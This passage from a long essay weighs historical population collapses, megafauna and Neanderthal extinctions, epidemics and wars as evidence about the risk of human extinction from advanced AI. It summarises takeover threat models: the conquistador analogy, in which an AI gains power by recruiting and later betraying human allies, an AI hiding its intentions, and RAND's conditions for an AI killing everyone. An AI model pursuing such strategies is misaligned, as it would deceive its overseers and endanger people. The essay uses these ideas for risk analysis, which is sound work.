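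The essay collection *Beyond Germs*, edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, goes further. In its summary, the University of Arizona Press calls the impact of disease "widely exaggerated" and lists warfare, enslavement, removal from land and the erasure of identity among the other causes. Kelton argues that colonial violence reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did. In the review *#106 Beyond Germs*, the medical geographer Decker (2017) finds the book's case against a purely biological explanation convincing, but suggests that demographers and infectious disease specialists would have broadened it.

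Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that conquerors, officials and missionaries who saw the collapse blamed it on disease, forced labour, excessive work, war and social dislocation.

Koch and colleagues accept that these things made the epidemics worse, but think disease caused most of the deaths. They point out that a single new disease typically killed about 30% of a population, and that at least eight arrived. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, 0.7^8, or about 6%, of the population would be left. The calculation leaves out births, and the diseases probably didn't all reach everyone. Even so, it shows that a population can fall by 90% without any single cause killing nearly everybody.

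Both explanations limit what we can infer from the Americas about a single new threat. In the disease explanation, the population collapsed because many separate epidemics followed one another. In the explanation that Jones and *Beyond Germs* prefer, it collapsed partly because people with power over the survivors kept mistreating them. The second is closer to what critics fear from AI, since it involves a more powerful group that takes control and cares little about the people already there.

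### A century or a few weeks

A population that loses 90% of its people over 100 years shrinks by an average of about 2.3% a year, since 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 0.977. At that rate, it halves every 30 years. To lose 90% in five years, it would have to shrink by 37% every year.

The next table converts several losses to a five-year scale, the time limit for a 10% catastrophe. For losses that took longer than five years, the last column assumes a steady decline.

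| Case | Time taken | Total loss | Loss in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | About 100 years | 90% | 11% |
| Central Mexico | 49 years | 87% | 18% |
| Moriori | 27 years | 94% | 40% |
| Malaria in the north-western United States, 1830–1840 | 10 years | 87% | 64% |
| Cocoliztli in Mexico | About 3 years | 80% | 80% |
| Smallpox in Iceland | 1 year | 36% | 36% |
| Influenza in Okak | About 2 months | 78% | 78% |

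The figures for the slow and fast cases also measure different things. A net decline of 2.3% a year can reflect fewer births as well as more deaths. In a society where births and deaths both normally ran at 4% a year, it could happen if deaths rose to 5.2% and births fell to 2.9%. Part of the loss in the Americas therefore consists of children who were never born, and some may consist of people whom officials stopped counting as Indigenous.

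By Koch and colleagues' figures, the Americas held about 12% of humanity in 1492, and the population decline there equaled about 11% of world population. That is slightly more than the central estimate for the Black Death, but the average loss in the first five years would have been only 1.3% of humanity, so the decline wouldn't count as a 10% catastrophe.

The fast cases are the better evidence for critics. Cocoliztli killed millions of people in a few years, if the usual figures are right, and malaria devastated the north-western United States within a decade. They show that a large regional population can lose most of its people too quickly for births to make up the loss. But none of them involved more than a few per cent of humanity, and some people survived each one.

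### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some writers on AI are more interested in how the conquerors gained power than in how many people died. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, discussed three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. Within a few years, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

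Kokotajlo was answering the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors had real but limited advantages. Their guns were slow to reload, many Spaniards swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and Cortés nearly lost everything more than once. They succeeded partly by recruiting local people. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, so at most about 1% of his army was Spanish. The Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region.

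In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk about the same cases, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A newcomer can start small, win one battle, and gain allies who help it win the next. An AI might similarly work through human supporters, without needing any extraordinary weapon.

Readers objected that the conquests succeeded mostly because of disease. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help in Asia. He also argued that smallpox weakened the American empires by creating chaos, which is still consistent with a small group exploiting a crisis. This is a reasonable answer about takeover, but it makes the cases harder to use as evidence of mass death. Afonso conquered ports without nearly wiping out their inhabitants, and the population collapse in the Americas depended heavily on germs that the Spaniards didn't understand.

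Three successes are also a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He didn't know how many attempts had failed elsewhere.

The analogy supports the claim that a small, capable group can gain control of a much larger population. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the conquerors needed local people to fight, farm, mine and pay tribute. The population collapsed even though the conquerors had good reasons to keep people alive, which to a critic shows that mass death can happen without anyone wanting it. An AI that could run the economy without human workers would have less reason than the Spaniards to keep people alive. Until then, it would depend on human allies, who could refuse to help.

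### What sceptics can say in reply

The simplest reply is that all these losses were regional. While the population of the Americas collapsed, most of humanity was unaffected. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the 90% loss and still considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, because the pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone. This reply is strong for natural diseases, but it leaves open whether a threat from AI would reach everyone.

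Sceptics can also point out that the populations in the table left descendants. More than 600,000 people in the United States now identify as Native Hawaiian or part Native Hawaiian, more than most estimates of the islands' population in 1778. Tens of thousands of people in Tasmania identify as Aboriginal, although Europeans long claimed that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out in 1876. Several of these populations recovered after falling very low.

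However, many of them recovered with outside help. Survivors married newcomers, and their children had access to food, medicine and trade from unaffected places. The survivors at Okak abandoned the settlement and moved to others along the coast. If the whole world suffered a similar loss, survivors would have no unaffected community to join. The survival of descendants is therefore good evidence that catastrophes leave some people alive, but weaker evidence that a few isolated survivors could rebuild.

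The size of the world's population gives sceptics a better argument. Small groups can vanish through bad luck at death rates that a large population would survive. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of surviving. A village of 200 would have a 13% chance of losing everyone (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). In a world of 8.2 billion, about 82 million people would survive, and the chance of losing everyone would be practically zero.

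That calculation only works if people's fates are mostly independent. They wouldn't be if everyone relied on the same failing food supply, for example, or if someone was hunting down the survivors.

### Is the Earth one island or many?

Suppose the world consists of ten regions, and a catastrophe has a 50% chance of killing everyone in each. If the regions' fates are independent, the chance that all ten die is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they always share the same fate, the chance is 50%. If there is a 10% chance that their fates are linked, the overall probability is about 5%, nearly all of it from the linked case. The numbers are invented, but they show that the probability of extinction depends far more on whether one cause can reach every region than on how deadly it is in any one of them.

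Populations have usually been separate enough that an infectious disease could devastate one and spare another. In 1918, New Zealand's administrators in Western Samoa let a ship carrying influenza land its passengers, and about 22% of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. Even in the Americas, where people had no previous exposure to Old World diseases, epidemics spread in local waves. Coastal Peru lost only about 10% of its people at first, while other parts of the Inca Empire lost 30–50%.

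The world is much more connected now. An infection can cross an ocean in a day, and most countries depend on long supply chains for food, fuel and medicine, so a government that closes its borders still has to find a way to feed its people. But there are also far more people than in 1492, spread over every continent, and many governments could detect a new disease and close their borders within days. Greater connection makes a very large catastrophe more likely, but such a catastrophe would not necessarily reach everyone.

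Some causes don't depend on connections between populations. The greenhouse gases that Vermeer's team considered would mix through the whole atmosphere, so a remote island would heat up along with everywhere else. Quarantine and distance offer no protection against a threat of that kind.

An opponent with goals could also overcome the separation between places, because it could search for villages it had missed, which a virus doesn't do. On the Chatham Islands, the Moriori had nowhere to hide from the invaders. Even there, the invaders killed only about 300 of the 1,660 Moriori directly. They enslaved most of the rest, many of whom later died of disease and mistreatment. The local cases therefore make a loss of 80% or 90% more plausible for any threat that reaches everyone. To argue for extinction, a critic still has to explain why the AI would pursue the survivors or make the whole planet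 uninhabitable.

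## Are extinctions of other species and other humans a better comparison?

People who fear AI often take the extinctions of animals and other kinds of human as the relevant precedents, because less capable species often died out when a more capable one arrived. On this view, the death tolls of plagues and wars have little relevance. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration reasoned this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related point about gorillas, whose fate "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves".

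People who agree that species extinctions are the best comparison can still reach very different estimates of the risk from AI. Grilo also thinks they are the best reference class, but he started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which gives a risk of one in a million a year. Starting from what happened to North America's large mammals after people arrived gives a yearly risk about a hundred times higher.

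### Before and after people arrived

Fossils suggest a background rate of about one extinction per species per million years, according to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. At that rate, about 4% of species die out in 40,000 years. Between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, as modern humans spread into new continents, the world lost 34% of its land mammals heavier than 10 kg. (Steinhardt describes this as 34% of all mammals, but the figure excludes smaller ones.) The next table breaks the losses down by region, and its third column covers the weight range that includes most adult humans.

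| Region | Over 10 kg | 50–150 kg | Over 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa south of the Sahara, and Arabia | 7 of 136 (5%) | 0 of 32 | 1 of 6 |
| South and South-East Asia | 8 of 97 (8%) | 3 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Northern Eurasia and North Africa | 22 of 96 (23%) | 3 of 23 | 8 of 8 |
| North America | 57 of 86 (66%) | 13 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| South and Central America | 51 of 93 (55%) | 11 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
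| Australasia | 38 of 56 (68%) | 13 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| World | 168 of 493 (34%) | 41 of 113 (36%) | 26 of 33 (79%) |

A newer count gives a similar result for the heaviest animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 plant-eating species that weighed at least 1,000 kg. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81%.

The effect of humans on extinctions is less clear when small animals are included. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) lists 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years, or 5.8% of 6,065. A background rate of one extinction per species per million years would have removed about 12%, more than the known losses. One reason may be that small mammals can die out without leaving fossils that people find. The background rate may also be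 too high for mammals. The paper estimates that the rate 126,000 years ago was only 0.04 extinctions per species per million years, which would have removed about 0.5% of mammals. Depending on which rate is right, the spread of humans either made no visible difference to mammals as a whole or multiplied their losses by about twelve. For large mammals, the increase is clear at either rate.

Africa's losses may have been low because its animals evolved alongside humans and their ancestors and so had time to adapt as hunters improved, or because the most vulnerable species had already died out. ABC Color's *Desaparición de megaherbívoros africanos* (2026) reports on a study that found Africa's giant plant-eaters began dying out 7.2 million years ago, long before people hunted them.

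### Did people or the climate kill them?

The last ice age was ending while many of these animals disappeared, so climate is the main rival explanation. Svenning and colleagues think it had little influence. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe but didn't wipe out large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives lived through many such climate changes, over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, and vanished from both continents only during the last one.

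The losses also came at different times in different places, 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, starting about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. In places where no earlier kind of human had lived, the well-dated extinctions all came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. It is hard to see how changes in climate could have produced that sequence.

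Andermann and colleagues compared the two explanations statistically by letting the extinction rate depend on a single quantity and checking how closely the resulting decline matched the known one. Human population density scored 96% for accuracy, global temperature 64%, and a constant extinction rate 59%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because human population and total extinctions both grew over the period, so many other growing quantities would also fit fairly well. The order in which the continents lost their animals is better evidence.

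Other researchers are less sure. *Destructive by nature?* notes that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, one that climate caused the extinctions and the other that humans did. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* includes environmental change among the causes, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence from South America inconclusive.

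Direct traces of hunting are scarce in some places, too. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea. Earlier researchers read a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo as a sign of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines the cut and concludes that the bone had dried out or fossilised before anyone made it. In North America, stone tools lie beside the remains of some huge mammals, but Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports on a study arguing that people could have scavenged the carcasses.

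Dates can also mislead. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated settlers hunting a species to extinction. The first settlers were few and left little behind, so archaeologists would tend to date the extinction more accurately than the settlers' arrival. The oldest known campsite in a region could therefore be younger than the last known mammoth, even if people had hunted mammoths to extinction there.

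Hunting was probably the main cause of the large mammal extinctions, but the comparison with AI holds even if climate played a fairly large role. If climate caused every extinction in northern Eurasia and North Africa, and half of those in the Americas, people would still have wiped out about 19% of large mammal species, counted region by region. That is nearly five times the background figure of 4%.

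### The other humans

Other kinds of human may be a better comparison than mammoths, because they made tools, lived in groups and needed much the same food and territory as our ancestors. At least seven of them lived in roughly the last 300,000 years, though experts disagree about which were separate species.

| Kind of human | Where they lived | Latest evidence | Contact with modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
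| *Homo heidelbergensis* | Africa and Europe | About 300,000 years ago | Some populations probably evolved into later species |
| *Homo naledi* | Southern Africa | About 240,000 years ago | Possible, but unproven |
| *Homo erectus* | Java, in its last known population | About 110,000 years ago | No sign of any |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Philippines | 50,000 years ago or earlier | Unknown |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | About 50,000 years ago | Possible, but unproven |
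| Denisovans | Asia | Between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago | Interbreeding |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | About 40,000 years ago | Interbreeding |

All seven are gone, but they shouldn't be counted as seven extinctions caused by a more capable rival. *Homo erectus* seems to have disappeared from Java before modern humans got there. Only the last four, at most, vanished around the time our ancestors reached their part of the world, and two of those have living descendants through interbreeding.

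Researchers know far more about the Neanderthals than about other extinct humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations for their extinction into four groups, more than one of which could be right: competition with modern humans, a changing environment, small populations, and absorption through interbreeding.

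*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 researchers on why the Neanderthals disappeared, asking them to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Competition, the explanation that best fits the analogy with AI, had the lowest average of the three types of cause, at 2.40, compared with 3.41 for demographic causes and 3.08 for environmental ones. Small population size scored highest of any single cause, at 4.44. A cognitive advantage of modern humans scored only 2.19, although a social advantage scored 3.19. The survey measures opinion, and fewer than a third of the researchers invited by email replied.

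A small population can be at risk of extinction even without a rival. In a band with five births in a generation, the chance that all the children are the same sex is 1 in 16. Inbreeding makes people less healthy, and people in a sparse population have trouble finding mates. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled these effects and found that they might have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, even if modern humans had no advantage over them and never met them.

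Climate alone explains the Neanderthals' extinction less well. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* simulates the last Neanderthals in Spain and Portugal and finds that severe cold spells greatly reduced their numbers, but could have wiped them out only if the population was already fragile. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the territory suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their numbers fell, and suggests that the surviving groups had become isolated from one another.

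Absorption wouldn't require anybody to die early. If newcomers contribute a share x of the genes in each generation, the Neanderthal share after k generations is (1 − x)^k. If x is 1%, the Neanderthal share takes 458 generations to fall to 1%, or about 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. If x is 0.4%, it takes about 29,000 years. The fuller model by Amadei and colleagues gives a similar range, 10,000 to 30,000 years, and assumes that modern humans had no advantage except much larger numbers. But the two groups shared Europe for only a few thousand years, so the model works only if they had already been in contact for a long time. Geneticists have found signs of interbreeding as early as 200,000 to 250,000 years ago, but the contact may not have been steady enough.

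None of these models rules out competition. Neanderthals had survived in small numbers through repeated changes in climate for hundreds of thousands of years, but disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. That timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The arrival of modern humans most likely finished off a population that was already vulnerable.

By the estimates that Amadei and colleagues use, there were only a few thousand Neanderthals, which is close to the 5,000-person threshold for human extinction in the 2022 tournament. Their end is therefore evidence about what can happen to the last few thousand members of a species, but not about how AI could reduce eight billion people on every continent to that number.

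### Turning the comparison into a probability

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used the record of species extinctions to set a starting probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction. He treated the share of species that died out after a more capable one arrived as the chance that humans would die out after AI arrived. He left other kinds of humans out of the calculation.

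His estimates for humans are high, but he thought it misleading to use them alone, because other intelligent animals have appeared without causing any extinctions that he knew of. He therefore also divided each figure by the number of great ape species (8) and primate species (450) to get the average effect of a new intelligent species. For genera (groups of related species), he divided by 4 and 72.

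| What died out, or may die out | Humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of very large animals | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Genera of very large animals | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He added figures for mammals that people introduced to new places, such as rats and cats on islands. These were all below 1%, and plant-eating mammals had no effect on the extinction of island birds. His full range was therefore 0 to 67%.

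For the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, the weighted arithmetic mean of his estimates is 6.69% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.524%. A more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907%. The first two means differ by a factor of nearly 13 because the estimates range over several orders of magnitude. In the first row of the table, for example, the arithmetic mean of the three figures is 18.8%, almost all of it from the 50%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is only 3.3%, because the 0.11% counts for as much as the 50%.

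Zeros widen the gap further. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each one with the smallest nonzero value, which still lowers the result a lot. Some of the zeros came from how he treated time. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large mammals, so an AI moving at the same pace would cause no extinctions in fifty years. But an AI might do as much computing in decades as all human brains had done before those animals died out, and in that case he assumed the full loss would happen within fifty years. He gave weight to both versions.

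The arithmetic mean is the better choice here, for the same reason it was better for alternative curves of war deaths. The result then depends mainly on the weight given to the human case. The four estimates for humans average 42%. Someone who gives that case a 10% chance of being the right comparison, and otherwise expects no extinction, gets an extinction probability of about 4%.

Choosing that weight is difficult. Humans are on the list because they caused so many extinctions, so using them alone would exaggerate the danger. But an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything would have little in common with the average monkey.

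Freitas-Groff applied the same method to resources. Humans use about half of the world's land, and wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. After the same divisions and the adjustment for time, the arithmetic mean for the first fifty years is 5.99%, slightly lower than the one for extinction. The geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 37 times lower than the one for extinction. His overall estimate of the share of resources that AI would control is much higher, at 16% to 26%, but it depends on other comparisons, such as the power of governments and corporations.

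### Was intelligence the reason?

In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who work on AI at Google and at universities in Montreal, argue that the comparison rests on a misreading of natural history. They accept that humans have wiped out less intelligent species, but they know of no other animal that has done so. They add that less intelligent life has wiped out more intelligent life. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

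Freitas-Groff mentions other examples of this kind, such as bacteria that may have frozen the planet and burrowing worms that may have wiped out some of the earliest animals. He also repeats an observation by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had any power over the fate of mice.

These cases show that intelligence isn't necessary for causing extinctions and that a lead in intelligence isn't always sufficient. They don't show that a very large lead would be safe. The example of the Devonian plants may support the critics' case, because the plants killed as a side effect. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament imagined an AI doing something similar by lowering the oxygen content of the air.

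The essay's better argument is that AI depends on people. Richards and colleagues say that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI could do none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and want to keep people alive. They allow that its interests could change if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, but they think this is unlikely for the foreseeable future and that people could intervene at each step.

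Steinhardt explains in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Extinction usually requires a newcomer that the victims haven't adapted to and that can survive without them. Human hunters met both conditions, and could eat plants and other animals as the last mammoths disappeared. An advanced AI would be new to people, but it could survive without them only once it could maintain and power itself.

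Richards and colleagues therefore give a good reason to doubt that AI would wipe people out while it still needs their work. That reason weakens as machines take over more of the work. Even before then, AI could need some people without protecting all of them. Spain's colonists in the Americas relied on workers, many of whom died anyway.

### Millennia or decades

Most of the extinctions took a long time. South American kill sites span about 10,000 years, and Svenning and colleagues reject the old idea that hunters swept across a continent in a "blitzkrieg" and quickly killed everything. The table converts several losses into an average chance of extinction per century for each species.

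| Group | Loss | Time taken | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any species, at Steinhardt's background rate | – | – | 0.01% |
| World's mammals over 10 kg | 34% | 36,000 years | 0.1% |
| World's mammals over 1,000 kg | 79% | 36,000 years | 0.4% |
| North America's mammals over 10 kg | 66% | About 10,000 years | 1.1% |
| All mammals, if current trends continue to 2100 | 9.8% | About 80 years | 12% |

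If North America's losses took only 3,000 years, as some researchers think, the chance rises to 3.6% per century. That is still far below Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade. The process would have to run about a hundred times faster than in the 10,000-year version to reach 10% in a decade.

A critic can reply that the pace depended on what humans could do. The fourth row describes people with spears, and the last describes people with farms, guns and chainsaws. Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammals are now dying out about 1,700 times as fast as they were 126,000 years ago. The 12% is projected from the current condition of threatened species, so it could be too high. But some past extinctions were also quick. New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people arriving. An AI that planned and acted much faster than humans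 might shorten the process further, although building mines, factories and power stations would still take time.

Slow extinctions are also a problem for sceptics who rely on death tolls, because a species can die out without ever suffering a disaster. Hunters could wipe out a species just by killing slightly more animals each year than were born. A population of one million that shrinks by 1% a year is down to its last animal in about 1,400 years. At that rate, humanity would take about as long to fall from 8.2 billion to 5,000, and no five-year period would meet the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. The record of plagues and wars is weak evidence about such a decline. But people keep records of births and deaths, so they would notice a steady fall and have centuries to respond.

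Mammoths couldn't work out why their numbers were falling, warn other herds or agree on a plan. People can do all of these things, and Freitas-Groff adds that they may get to design the AI, which is a reason to think his estimates are too high. He still leans slightly towards thinking the estimates are too low, because an AI might be far more intelligent in absolute terms than any species that has existed and might be able to improve itself. Neanderthals could also plan and cooperate, but they are weak evidence that such abilities don't help, because nobody knows how much competition contributed to their extinction.

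### Living under human control

Many animals survived the arrival of humans, and some now exist only because people keep them. The aurochs, a large wild ox, is extinct in the wild, but the world's cattle descend from it. Much the same happened to one or both species of domestic camel. Very few mammal species weighing less than 10 kg died out on the continents in the prehistoric wave of extinctions.

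Most large mammals that avoided extinction still fared badly. Svenning and colleagues cite a genetic study of 139 living large mammal species, which found that more than 90% had suffered severe population declines in prehistoric times and that none had grown significantly in number. About 47% of living mammals that weigh 10 kg or more are now vulnerable to extinction or worse. Bostrom's gorillas are another example, since they still exist but have little influence over what happens to them.

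Species extinctions are therefore better evidence that people could lose control of their future than that everyone would die. Each species' fate depended partly on whether humans wanted to eat it, farm it, clear its habitat or protect it. Europe has more than 160 times as many beavers and wild bison as it had in the early 1960s, largely because people became more willing to tolerate them. Critics who use this record to argue that AI is likely to cause human extinction need a reason to expect AI systems to treat people as early hunters treated mammoths, rather than keep some people alive.

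## Does the record apply to a technology without precedent?

Critics say that plagues and wars are a poor guide to what an AI more capable than people would do, because nobody has yet faced one. Whether they are right depends partly on why past catastrophes did not kill everyone. Diseases run short of hosts, distance protects some communities, armies stop once they have won, and survivors adapt. If these factors would also limit the harm from AI, the record is relevant however new the technology is.

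### Diseases that run out of hosts

When a disease spreads by contact, an infected animal meets fewer others as the population thins out. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) explains that below a certain population density, the pathogen dies out before its host does. Suppose each infected person would at first infect three others, everyone infected dies, and contacts fall in proportion to the number of people left. The outbreak begins to shrink once two-thirds of people have caught the disease. Under the standard equations for epidemics, about 6% of people, or some 490 million today, would never be infected.

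A scarcity of hosts does not always stop a disease in animals. A pathogen can persist in a second species that tolerates it and go on infecting the vulnerable species down to the last individual. The chytrid fungus, which survives in tadpoles and in tolerant kinds of frog, has wiped out more than 70 species of amphibian. A disease can also keep spreading at any density if each infected animal makes the same number of contacts however few others remain, as can happen with sexually transmitted infections. But *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper on a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reports no known case of a pathogen with only one host species driving that host entirely to extinction. McCallum and colleagues cite a count of 833 extinctions, only 31 of them attributed to disease, though they think researchers overlook many such cases.

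Unlike a pathogen, an AI would not breed in people, so it could not run out of hosts. As Richards and colleagues argue, it would still depend on people until machines could maintain and power themselves. After that, it would be more like the chytrid fungus, because its numbers would not fall as its victims died.

### Distance and quarantine

Isolation protected several Pacific islands from the 1918 influenza. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 places. Four monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone land. Tasmania, one of the four, kept the disease out until August 1919 and lost 0.81 people per 1,000. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms go ashore, and lost 52 and 190 per 1,000.

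Quarantine can't explain all of the difference, since New Zealand had no systematic border control and lost 7.4 people per 1,000. Distance alone rarely helped. McLeod and colleagues could identify only one South Pacific area with no reported influenza, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji. The successful places mostly delayed the disease, which they could do because officials had some warning. Tasmania, for example, imposed its quarantine after cases appeared in New South Wales.

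Isolation is harder to maintain now. By 2009, commercial airlines reached every Pacific Island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

Critics can add that software crosses borders without ships or aircraft, and that an AI hiding its intentions would give no warning. Sceptics can answer that a program on an island's computers would need some physical means to kill the islanders, and that remote communities have few machines an AI could use against them. Distance would therefore do little to stop an AI from gaining influence, but might save some people from an attack, unless the attack changed the environment of the whole planet.

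### Armies that stop when they win

Most wars end with the losers still alive. Some governments nevertheless insist on total victory. According to a Rorotoko article about a book on how wars end, they may fight on regardless of losses if they expect the enemy to break any peace agreement and attack again. But even total victory usually means annexing or occupying the enemy's territory or changing its government, because a defeated enemy under occupation is no longer a threat.

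Like human victors who spared the people they defeated, an AI that wanted security might stop once people were harmless, leaving them alive but without control of their future. Critics doubt that human restraint is a good guide here. Human victors could tax the people they defeated and put them to work. Enemies have also spared each other's cities and prisoners because they had their own to protect, and an AI might have neither. Still, killing people who have become harmless takes effort, so critics need to explain why an AI would bother. It might regard them as a future threat, or want something that they are using.

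### Survivors who adapt

Archaeologists have found that populations tend to cope better with disasters after experiencing several. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population size. In about a third of the downturns, the index fell by more than half. Regions with more frequent downturns tended to have shallower ones and recover more fully.

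The record of past population downturns is good evidence that people can survive a wide variety of shocks, but it gives limited reassurance about AI. If resilience comes from repeated experience, people have none with an AI that is trying to kill them. The median downturn lasted 98 years. Survivors of a drought can spend generations learning to live in a drier place because the drought does not adapt to what they do, whereas an AI could.

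Modern societies have advantages such as science, stockpiles and possibly other AI systems that would help defend them, but they also depend on one another in ways that prehistoric people did not. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that this interdependence makes the long survival of early humans an uncertain guide, even to natural hazards.

### What RAND found

The most direct examination of whether these brakes would hold is a 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer's team. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. It found that engineered disease and very strong greenhouse gases might overcome the brakes, but nuclear weapons probably would not. People could also survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles.

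Vermeer says in Scientific American that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need all four of an aim of extinction, physical control, human help and independence from people to succeed. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The requirement that extinction be the AI's aim is the most doubtful. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Vermeer's claim about accidents may be true of the scenarios his team studied but not of this one. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three fields the team examined. A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that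 critics should name a method the team had missed. The request is reasonable, but people's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that a more capable AI would fail too.

The other three requirements are all abilities, and an AI with one of them would probably have the others. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of having each ability. If the abilities are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%, but if they always occur together, it is 50%. A long list of requirements can therefore make extinction look less likely than it is.

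### Two versions of the novelty reply

Some critics conclude that the record is irrelevant because deaths from a new kind of cause would not follow the distribution that produced past death tolls, so no curve fitted to those tolls applies. Others conclude only that the old distribution deserves less weight.

If the record is irrelevant, sceptics can no longer use it to justify a low starting probability, but its irrelevance doesn't justify a high one. Both sides then have to rely on judgement, and judgements about unprecedented threats vary widely. For engineered pathogens, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord puts the risk at up to 1 in 30 this century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the probability of full extinction "extremely low". He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction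 or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI.

Some new technologies have a precedent in nature. When physicists planned powerful particle colliders, some people worried that the collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies without catastrophe, which is some evidence that the machines are safe. Advanced AI has no similarly close precedent in nature. The nearest is the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species.

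Giving the record less weight is easier to defend than dismissing it, because some of the brakes would probably slow an AI down. The calculation is a weighted average. If w is the probability that the old distribution applies to AI, then

P(extinction) = w × P(extinction, if it applies) + (1 − w) × P(extinction, if it does not)

Suppose someone is 80% sure that the old distribution applies, and that it implies a 0.1% chance of extinction per century. If it doesn't apply, they put the chance at 10%. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.08%. If they replace the 0.1% with one in a billion, Grilo's figure for war, the total falls to 2.00%. The huge disagreement over which curve to fit therefore hardly matters to anyone who takes novelty even moderately seriously. But to reach 10% overall while remaining 80% confident in the record, they would have to put the chance of extinction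 at about 50% if the record doesn't apply.

### Did better weapons make wars deadlier?

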